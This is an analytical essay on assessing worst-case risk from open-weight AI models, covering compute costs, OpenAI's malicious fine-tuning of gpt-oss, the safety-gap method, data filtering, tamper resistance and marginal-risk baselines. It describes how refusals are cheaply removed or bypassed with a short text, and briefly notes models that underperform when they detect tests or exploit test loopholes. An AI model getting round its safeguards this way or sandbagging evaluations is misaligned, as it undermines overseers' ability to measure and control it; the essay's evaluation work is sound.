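Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why AI abilities spread from the richest companies to others over time. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h gives the amount of computing that money buys, and f_a gives the performance that computing yields. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance gets cheaper (the *access effect*) and a given budget buys more performance (the *performance effect*). A large company reaches a new ability first, a smaller company later and an individual later still, but by then the large company has usually reached newer abilities.

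By their figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. Suppose a company spends $100 million to train the first model with some dangerous ability. If the same trends applied, a group with $1 million could train its own after about 3.6 years, and a person with $10,000 after a little over seven. Language models may improve at a different rate, and Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, which would lengthen the wait. But if the company publishes its weights, the group and the person can use the model without waiting and pay only to run it.

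Running costs have fallen too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Rental prices for newer chips rose in 2026, so they do not explain any further fall in running costs that year. H200 rental prices rose 160% and B200 prices 120% after January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median list price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the oldest chips got cheaper.

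Better software and chips offset some of the rise in H200 rents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much. Rents rose by more than that, so someone who rented the same chips to run the same model probably paid more in late 2026 than at the start of the year. People mostly save money by switching to a smaller model that now performs as well.

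The most useful number for forecasting access is how long small models take to catch up with the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best model that runs on one top gaming graphics card matches the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-weight model from LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

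Osman (2026) is more cautious, forecasting in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models on AISI's hacking tests, so the card would be about two years behind them. His forecast may be too pessimistic, but the two estimates also cover different tasks. A small model can master short science questions more easily than long programming or hacking jobs, so I would expect the 6-to-12-month figure to hold for advice and the two-year figure for autonomous work.

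### Who can run what

The table applies these costs to four kinds of user as of December 2026. The entries are judgements that depend as much on the resources assumed for each user as on the technology. An individual has a gaming card or a few hundred dollars. A criminal group has tens of thousands of dollars and one capable technician. A company can spend millions a year. According to Runpod, Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators to serve Kimi K3 properly, which would cost about $5.3 million a year at Nebius's B300 price. A state has its own data centres and specialists.

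Export controls may limit how many chips some states can get, but some chips get through anyway. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which is consistent with large-scale smuggling. A chip shortage mainly limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once, since one server is enough to run a single copy.

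| User | Can run now | Probably a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | At home, a model of about 30 billion weights, or a much larger one slowly on several thousand dollars' worth of equipment. Through a host, almost any open-weight model | At home, a model that matches today's best closed models on short tests but not on long tasks. Through a host, open-weight models close to or beyond today's best closed ones |
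| Criminal group | The largest open-weight models on a rented server, for days or weeks at a time and without a host reading the requests | Newer and stronger models in the same way, with smaller ones running permanently on its own machines |
| Company | The largest open-weight models around the clock, retrained for its own work | The same with newer models, at a lower cost per task where a smaller model will do |
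| State | Many copies of the largest models at once, fully retrained, and any closed model whose weights it has stolen | More copies of stronger models, up to the limit of its chips and electricity |

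## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can also retrain it, so its behaviour at release doesn't limit what it can do for them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release. One test consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model refused to answer and scored about 0%. The researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and it beat OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score, about 20%. An assessor who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model couldn't help an attacker.

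Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without erasing its knowledge. Anyone who holds the weights can usually undo that training cheaply. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo even unusually resistant safeguards.

Sending requests to the released model and scoring its answers gives only a lower bound on its worst-case capability. Tse and colleagues say developers must also simulate attacks on the weights before an open-weight release. The main technique is *malicious fine-tuning*, in which testers train the model further to find out how capable an attacker could make it. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the best-known example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

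### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200. At Nebius's October 2026 price of $5.40 an hour for an H200, $1 million buys about 185,000 hours, or 9% of that run, while $9 million buys nearly 80%. Towards the top of the assumed budget, then, the attacker mostly lacks the skill and data to build such a model, not the chips.

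The researchers did two kinds of malicious fine-tuning:

- *Anti-refusal training* makes the model comply with requests it would have declined. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.
- *Domain-specific capability training* makes the model better at a dangerous subject. OpenAI ran it separately for biology and for hacking, using the same reinforcement learning software (which rewards a model for successful answers) that it uses for its own reasoning models.

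The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from the ordinary version with jailbreaks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. So if fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, that was evidence that it was also below High.

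### The biology results

For the biology version, the researchers trained the model on specialist questions and on lab protocols containing deliberate mistakes, and had it practice searching the web. They then ran four main tests. The expert scores below come from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
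| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answer, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: correcting mistakes in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the experts | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
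| TroubleshootingBench: correcting mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the experts | Below | Significantly above the others |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. The paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card tested the release version and ranks o3 first on that test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

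Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals, which suggests that much of the danger was already in the released weights or on the web. Scores didn't improve when the researchers used more computing at answer time by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most popular answer.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but did not significantly advance them. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, but the researchers did not find that this had made the model less capable.

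### The hacking results

The hacking version gained much less. The researchers trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on that test rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

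The team also used five cyber ranges, where the model has to carry out a whole attack. The designers rated four of them easy and one medium. All the models, including o3, scored 0% unless they received hints.

Removing refusals couldn't help with hacking because the original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests. Browsing didn't help much either, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that have little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general long tasks, so specialist training had less to add.

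The researchers tried other ways to raise the score, including training on examples of successful attacks and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once, using the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

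If p is 10%, a 75% chance of success takes 14 attempts when they are independent and about 174 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated 367. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, and with an open-weight model each might cost well under a dollar, but someone attacking a live network would probably set off alarms long before then.

These results are now dated. In 2025, the researchers reported that every model they had tested was meaningfully below High in hacking. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", a level above High, so matching the best closed model is no longer evidence that a model is safe. The method still works, but testers now need to compare against a model that is itself below the danger level.

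### What the comparison can and can't support

OpenAI did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same malicious fine-tuning or tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. They did not have the capacity to retrain every rival. As a rough indication of how much tools might help, they included in the comparison a commercial research product that reportedly combines R1 with web browsing.

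The unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so the evidence for OpenAI's finding that the release added little is, if anything, stronger than it appears from the scores. It also makes the rivals look safer than they were, so quoting their scores from this study as their worst-case capability would be a mistake. The finding that gpt-oss was below High depends on whether OpenAI had judged o3 correctly and whether its own team had tried hard enough, not on the rivals.

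### What outside reviewers changed

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days using obtainable data. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

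Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on the three other biology tests METR looked at, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. The draft's version of the test overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI fixed it and retested every model. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate mistakes to the fine-tuning data, so that the simulated attacker trained the model on its weakest skill.

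METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by inability. In response, OpenAI reported results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed, so readers can see how much the biology training added.

OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent request, for clear criteria on when to call a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compares with o3, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

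OpenAI said that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to 8. In total, OpenAI received 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent.

METR's review was not fully independent. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its text before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR deleted a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

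METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or what a better-resourced group could do with them. It gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes its own version. The start-up might mean no harm but have much better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and anyone could use the model it published.

### The safety gap

Malicious fine-tuning on OpenAI's scale is expensive, but a tester can get a rough idea of how much refusals are hiding for much less. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for this purpose. It uses the formula

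effective dangerous capability = test accuracy × compliance rate

*Accuracy* is the model's score on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions, chosen because someone who can answer them probably knows related dangerous things. *Compliance rate* is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. The *safety gap* is the increase in the model's effective dangerous capability after a tester removes its safeguards. A direct test would ask the model dangerous questions and check its answers against an expert's, but the researchers knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

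They tried the method on Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Biology accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% beforehand and reached up to 95% afterwards. To see what this means for the gap, suppose that every model went from 5% to 95%:

| Model | Accuracy | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
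|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 | 0.77 |

The real compliance rates varied, but the pattern was the same. Most of the released models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, while the scores of the versions without safeguards rose with size. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same trend. Larger models know more but also refuse more reliably, so testing only the released version misses the most capability in the largest models, which matter most. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the gap between the two versions before deciding how large a model to train.

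The table probably understates the growth. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right. If the models guess whenever they don't know, 55% accuracy means knowing 40% of the answers, and 85% means knowing 80%. The share of answers known then doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy grows by only about half.

Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the formula can also give too high a figure, because it multiplies the two rates and a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on the same subject. They found that some ways of removing safeguards lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice tests didn't show this drop. The study covered only two families of models, both with fairly basic safeguards.

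The safety gap measures only the capability that refusals hide. It doesn't include anything an attacker could add by further training, so it can't replace tests that use malicious fine-tuning. A dangerous model can also have a gap near zero. gpt-oss had almost no gap in OpenAI's hacking tests because it never refused. AISI likewise reports that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and AISI got round this by asking again. When safeguards hide this little, the score on release day is fairly informative.

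### How rarely developers do these tests

There is broad agreement in principle that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). However, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper, that existing tests mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four *proportional evaluation* approaches. They also reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family's testing met all four approaches, and most met none.

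Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights, with three existing open-weight models. Meta found it no more capable in hacking or biology and released it. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, since one expert can fine-tune the model and share the result with everyone else. Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive test would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it in future.

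Refusals may have distorted Meta's comparison as well. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, Code World Model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out, which Meta calls a "soft refusal". This may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hard challenges. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the same model reportedly never refused, but the two companies may have counted refusals or set up the model differently. A gap of one challenge is too small to rank the two models when refusals may have lowered gpt-oss's score.

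The computing required may be part of the reason so few developers do better. Casper and colleagues note that there is no standard procedure for these tests and that trying every possible modification would take far too much computing. Outsiders may simply lack the hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit could not remove safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama on their eight H100s, so they had to write separate code for that model. Kimi K3 has nearly seven times as many weights.

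### When the estimate is too low

In a release decision, underestimating a model's worst-case capability deserves more attention than overestimating it, because a developer can't take the weights back after publishing them. An overestimate may delay a useful release, but the developer can still publish later.

The most common cause is probably *under-elicitation*, meaning that the testers didn't try hard enough. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that eight hours of computing on an H100 improved an agent's score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%. An agent that had solved 50 challenges out of 100, for example, would now solve more than 70. Even at the H200 price, eight hours cost less than $45. The paper recommends that testers keep increasing their effort until scores stop rising, and show that they have stopped.

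gpt-oss improved far less in hacking despite a much larger assumed budget. The difference may come from how thoroughly a developer has trained a model before release. An assessor therefore can't correct an untuned score by adding a standard 40%, and has to test the model in question.

Even careful testers may not bring out everything a model can do. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. Meta gave its agents only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, though it found that successes usually came well before the limit. Wallace and colleagues' training data included no examples of previously unknown real-world flaws. They also note that better software around a model, such as a system that hands parts of a task to several copies, has improved results elsewhere.

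The software used with a model can also improve after the test. Coefficient Giving, in *Capability evaluations are not on track*, points out that further training, tools and new ways of organising a model's work all change its performance, which makes today's results hard to interpret. A published model's worst-case capability can rise every time someone releases a better tool for using it, even though its weights stay the same. Assessors should date their release-day tests and repeat them when methods improve.

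Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and might underperform on tests as a result. Some models also exploit loopholes in a test, which raises their scores.

### When the estimate is too high

A model may have seen a test's answers before or be able to find them online. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, so OpenAI blocked certain websites when models took the test with a browser. For the hacking challenges, it blocked sites and pages that gave solutions. For TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists to write out procedures from their own labs that weren't available online. All the models scored below the strong expert on that test, but they also did on ProtocolQA, so exposure to the answers doesn't fully explain their scores.

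Scoring rules can inflate a result too. Meta counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each one has a 65% chance of passing. That rule is reasonable for an attacker who can retry freely, but it greatly overstates the model's usefulness to one who gets a single chance.

OpenAI's own engineers are also unusually capable attackers. They had the company's training software, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. The result is a reasonable upper bound for a well-funded team, but it would greatly overstate what an individual with a gaming graphics card could do alone.

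The hardest problem is that a good test score may not carry over to real tasks. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts at writing about biological threats but not at fixing failed experiments, and it can't process images, which limits its use in lab work that often depends on what people see. Hacking tests have similar gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ten attempts by Kimi K3 to take over a simulated company network, one of which succeeded. The testers take this as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it a way in. But the network had no active defenders, triggering an alert carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a path for the attacker to find.

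## Whether filtered training data and tamper resistance lower the estimate

Developers of open-weight models increasingly cite protections they put in place before release. Some of these can lower an estimate of worst-case capability, but only if they still work after someone downloads the model. Monitoring, account bans and request filters don't, though a hosting company may add its own for its customers.

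Every copy of a model keeps its refusal training, but that training is easy to defeat even without retraining the model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked Moonshot's newest open-weight model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used the same short piece of text each time to get round its refusals. An assessor should therefore not lower the estimate because a model refuses harmful requests.

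The two remaining protections are more promising. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to be harder to tamper with later.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold hazardous information, while data filtering is meant to keep it from learning that information. Suppose removing the refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95%. Under the safety-gap formula, a model that scores 80% on the related knowledge test would go from 0.04 to 0.76. If filtering had cut its test score to 30%, it would go from 0.015 to 0.285, and most of the 0.285 would come from guessing on four-option questions.

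O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that stood in for dangerous knowledge. A word search then passed the training documents that contained fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

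The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a second version that presented the options separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on subjects unrelated to biology did not measurably drop.

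The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on the biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

This is a strong scientific result, but the attack was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $184 at Nebius's October 2026 price. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, with a budget in the millions, could afford more than 5,000 such runs. That attacker might run out of useful specialist text before running out of money, so the result doesn't show that either $200 or $2 million would restore the knowledge. It sets a minimum price, but the actual price is unknown. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may learn more from each document, and that nobody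 yet knows whether they need stricter filtering.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text can also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. But they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test doesn't show whether filtered models could help a novice apply a text that the novice can't follow, which is what an assessor would most like to know.

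### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

When OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, it also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same cut. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two had similar scores on biology tests and on general tests.

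The two studies are less contradictory than they look. In a hypothetical case, a fact appears in 1,000 documents and a model needs to see it 50 times to learn it. Halving the data leaves 500 documents, which is still enough, but removing 99% of them leaves 10, which is too few. This shows why the share that remains matters more than the amount removed. The comparison with o4-mini is also rough, because the two models differ in more than their biology data.

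Casper and colleagues conclude from such results that filtering can work, but that its success depends on how the developer does it. Outsiders can rarely check this, because model cards usually omit how much data the developer removed. A developer's statement that it "filtered hazardous data" is therefore no reason to lower an estimate. Such a statement would have lowered the estimate for gpt-oss, but OpenAI's own test found nothing to justify lowering it.

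### Making a model hard to retrain

Tamper-resistant training tries to make dangerous knowledge that a model already has hard to recover. One method, *circuit breaking*, changes the model so that harmful text no longer produces internal activity like it did before, while the activity for harmless text stays nearly the same. Developers can combine this with *latent adversarial training*, in which they disturb the model's internal activity to bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway.

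These methods work about as well as filtering against ordinary questioning, and O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice version of their test. They chose it for comparison because an earlier study had found it the most tamper-resistant of the available methods. Retraining still undid it quickly, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a business that adapted the model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

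Other researchers' results are no better. O'Brien and colleagues cite about ten studies in which attackers undid the existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer. At the speed of their own runs, 300 steps would take half an hour and cost less than $6, though the amount of work per step varies between studies. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method, which simulates attacks during training, because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found that it held up poorly against retraining and made the model less fluent.

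Circuit breaking is more useful when combined with filtering. It stopped the models from using a passage supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage, as a determined user would. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. On the present evidence, filtering a whole subject adds some burden and tamper-resistant training adds hardly any.

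### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried something similar for hacking with a new model, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as this training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Its stated aim, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, was not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

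Moonshot measured the effect of the data removal with an unpublished test, xdev-bench-hard, in which the model gets a hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw and has to build a working attack. Within three attempts, a build trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released build solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash.

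Few developers publish a with-and-without comparison, and Maier rightly welcomes this one. But the test was probably very small. All four scores are what a test of 21 tasks would produce, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 correct. So is the 57.1% for GLM-5.3 (12 correct) in a table published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, which could easily be luck.

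The score rose by 57 points between Kimi K3 and the unfiltered build, and filtering lowered it by less than 10. Taken at face value, these scores imply that about five-sixths of the improvement came without the security data, or from security data that the filter missed.

The gap between the two builds also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% within three attempts would mean about 54% and 43% on each attempt. That difference is a real handicap for an attacker who gets one try, but with ten tries both builds would succeed more than 99% of the time.

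Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. Outsiders have since tested the model, but not the effect of the filtering. Struppek and colleagues tested only whether its refusals hold. The model came first among open-weight models in a public ranking reported by IT之家, but that ranking measures how well models serve ordinary users. The British and American institutes that tested the original Kimi K3 do not appear to have published an equivalent test of K3.1 Pro. They found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to the website of the US standards agency NIST. K3.1 Pro may well do better, and its filtered data is no reason to assume otherwise. To repeat Moonshot's comparison, outsiders would need its test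 and the unfiltered build as well as the published weights.

Maier's account mentions no attempt to restore the skill. An attacker could train the released build on security exercises, which is roughly the training that Moonshot left out. Until someone tries this, 90.5% is a better working estimate of the model's worst case on that test than 81.0%, and an attacker could exceed 90.5% by training further than Moonshot did.

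### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of experimental facts published in specialist papers. A model that never sees those papers can't easily work the facts out by reasoning, but it can still write code or summarise a contract. This fits Casper and colleagues' finding across studies that filtering out an entire field of science gives lasting protection. Filtering works less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as toxicity. It is still unclear whether models can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources.

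Hacking is mostly a use of programming skill. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand how unexpected input makes the program misbehave, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. A model can also practise without specialist texts, because a computer shows immediately whether an attempt worked. A developer that filtered out everything useful to hackers would therefore lose much of the model's value as a programmer. Casper and colleagues describe filtering for such dual-use skills as an unresolved problem, and Moonshot's figures suggest that removing only the material explicitly about security doesn't achieve much.

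The advantage in biology is also limited, because a filtered model that can browse the web can look up part of what it never learned. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier OpenAI work found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk tests. Filtering should help most where the knowledge is hard to find or understand.

### How much credit to give

If testers have already removed the refusals from the published weights, retrained the model on the dangerous subject and let it browse the web, their score already reflects any effect of the protections, so lowering the estimate further for filtering would count that effect twice. The assessor needs to consider a separate reduction only when no such test exists and the estimate has to start from a similar model without the protections.

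In that case, the credit should be no larger than the difference that remains after a realistic attack and should apply only to the subject and size of attacker that testers tried. The table gives a default for each protection and the evidence that would justify changing it.

| Protection | Default credit | Evidence that would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, bans and request filters | None for private copies | For a host's customers only: proof that the host enforces its own controls |
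| Refusal training | None | None seems likely at present |
| Tamper-resistant training | None against a skilled user | Outside testers fail to undo it with the assumed attacker's budget, on harmless as well as dangerous data |
| Reducing the share of dangerous data | None | A comparison with an unfiltered build of the same model |
| Filtering out a whole field, such as hazardous biology | A modest reduction in what the model knows unaided, and none for material the user can supply | The same comparison at the size of the released model, repeated after heavy retraining and with browsing allowed |
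| Filtering security data | None, so use the unfiltered build's score where there is one | The released build still falls clearly short after retraining on security tasks, on a test large enough to rule out luck |

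## Choosing what to compare the model with

To estimate what a model's release changes, an assessor has to subtract a baseline from the model's worst-case score, and the result depends heavily on which baseline they choose. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about a release because they chose different baselines.

### Marginal risk, step by step

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate of marginal risk into six steps. One study they assessed was Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing (sending scam emails that look personal). The steps below combine their comments on that paper with an invented example about a gang of scammers.

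1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. Hazell did this clearly: low-skilled scammers plan the campaign and leave the writing to a language model. The invented gang writes 1,000 personal emails a month by hand.
2. *Measure the existing risk.* Suppose 200 of the emails reach an inbox and 5% of those find a victim, which makes 10 victims a month. Hazell described some successful scams but not how much harm they do overall. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a phishing scenario that starts from a world with no significant use of AI. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), takes such starting figures from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review.
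3. *Assess the existing defences.* The gang loses 80% of its emails to filters. Filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, so better prose doesn't necessarily get more emails through. Hazell wrote little about how well such protections work.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* With an open-weight model, the gang sends 5,000 equally good emails, 1,000 arrive, and the number of victims rises from 10 to 50. But if the gang has time to defraud only 25 people a month, the increase is 15, not 40. Kapoor and colleagues criticise a study of disinformation for a similar gap, because it covered the cost of writing posts but not of distributing them.
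5. *Estimate how easily defenders can adapt.* To bring the gang back to 10 victims, filters would have to stop 96% of its emails instead of 80%.
6. *State the assumptions.* The example assumes that recipients don't grow warier as scams multiply, and that the gang had no AI model before. The second assumption is doubtful. If a closed chatbot was already writing the emails, the open-weight model may add almost nothing.

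Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two other kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it to be considerable for faked sexual images, because open image models let people without technical skills depict a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop, and users could easily get round any guardrails.

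The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024 and depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. GLM-5.3 has since given anyone with enough hardware access to a model with strong hacking abilities, so an assessor would need to repeat the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework can't by itself decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

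### Monitoring instead of restriction

The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, applied the same idea to national policy. On 30 July 2024 it concluded that the evidence on open models' marginal risks and benefits was too weak either to justify mandatory restrictions or to rule them out permanently (NTIA, 2024). It recommended that the government monitor open models, compare the evidence it collects with "thresholds of concern" and then consider whether to act.

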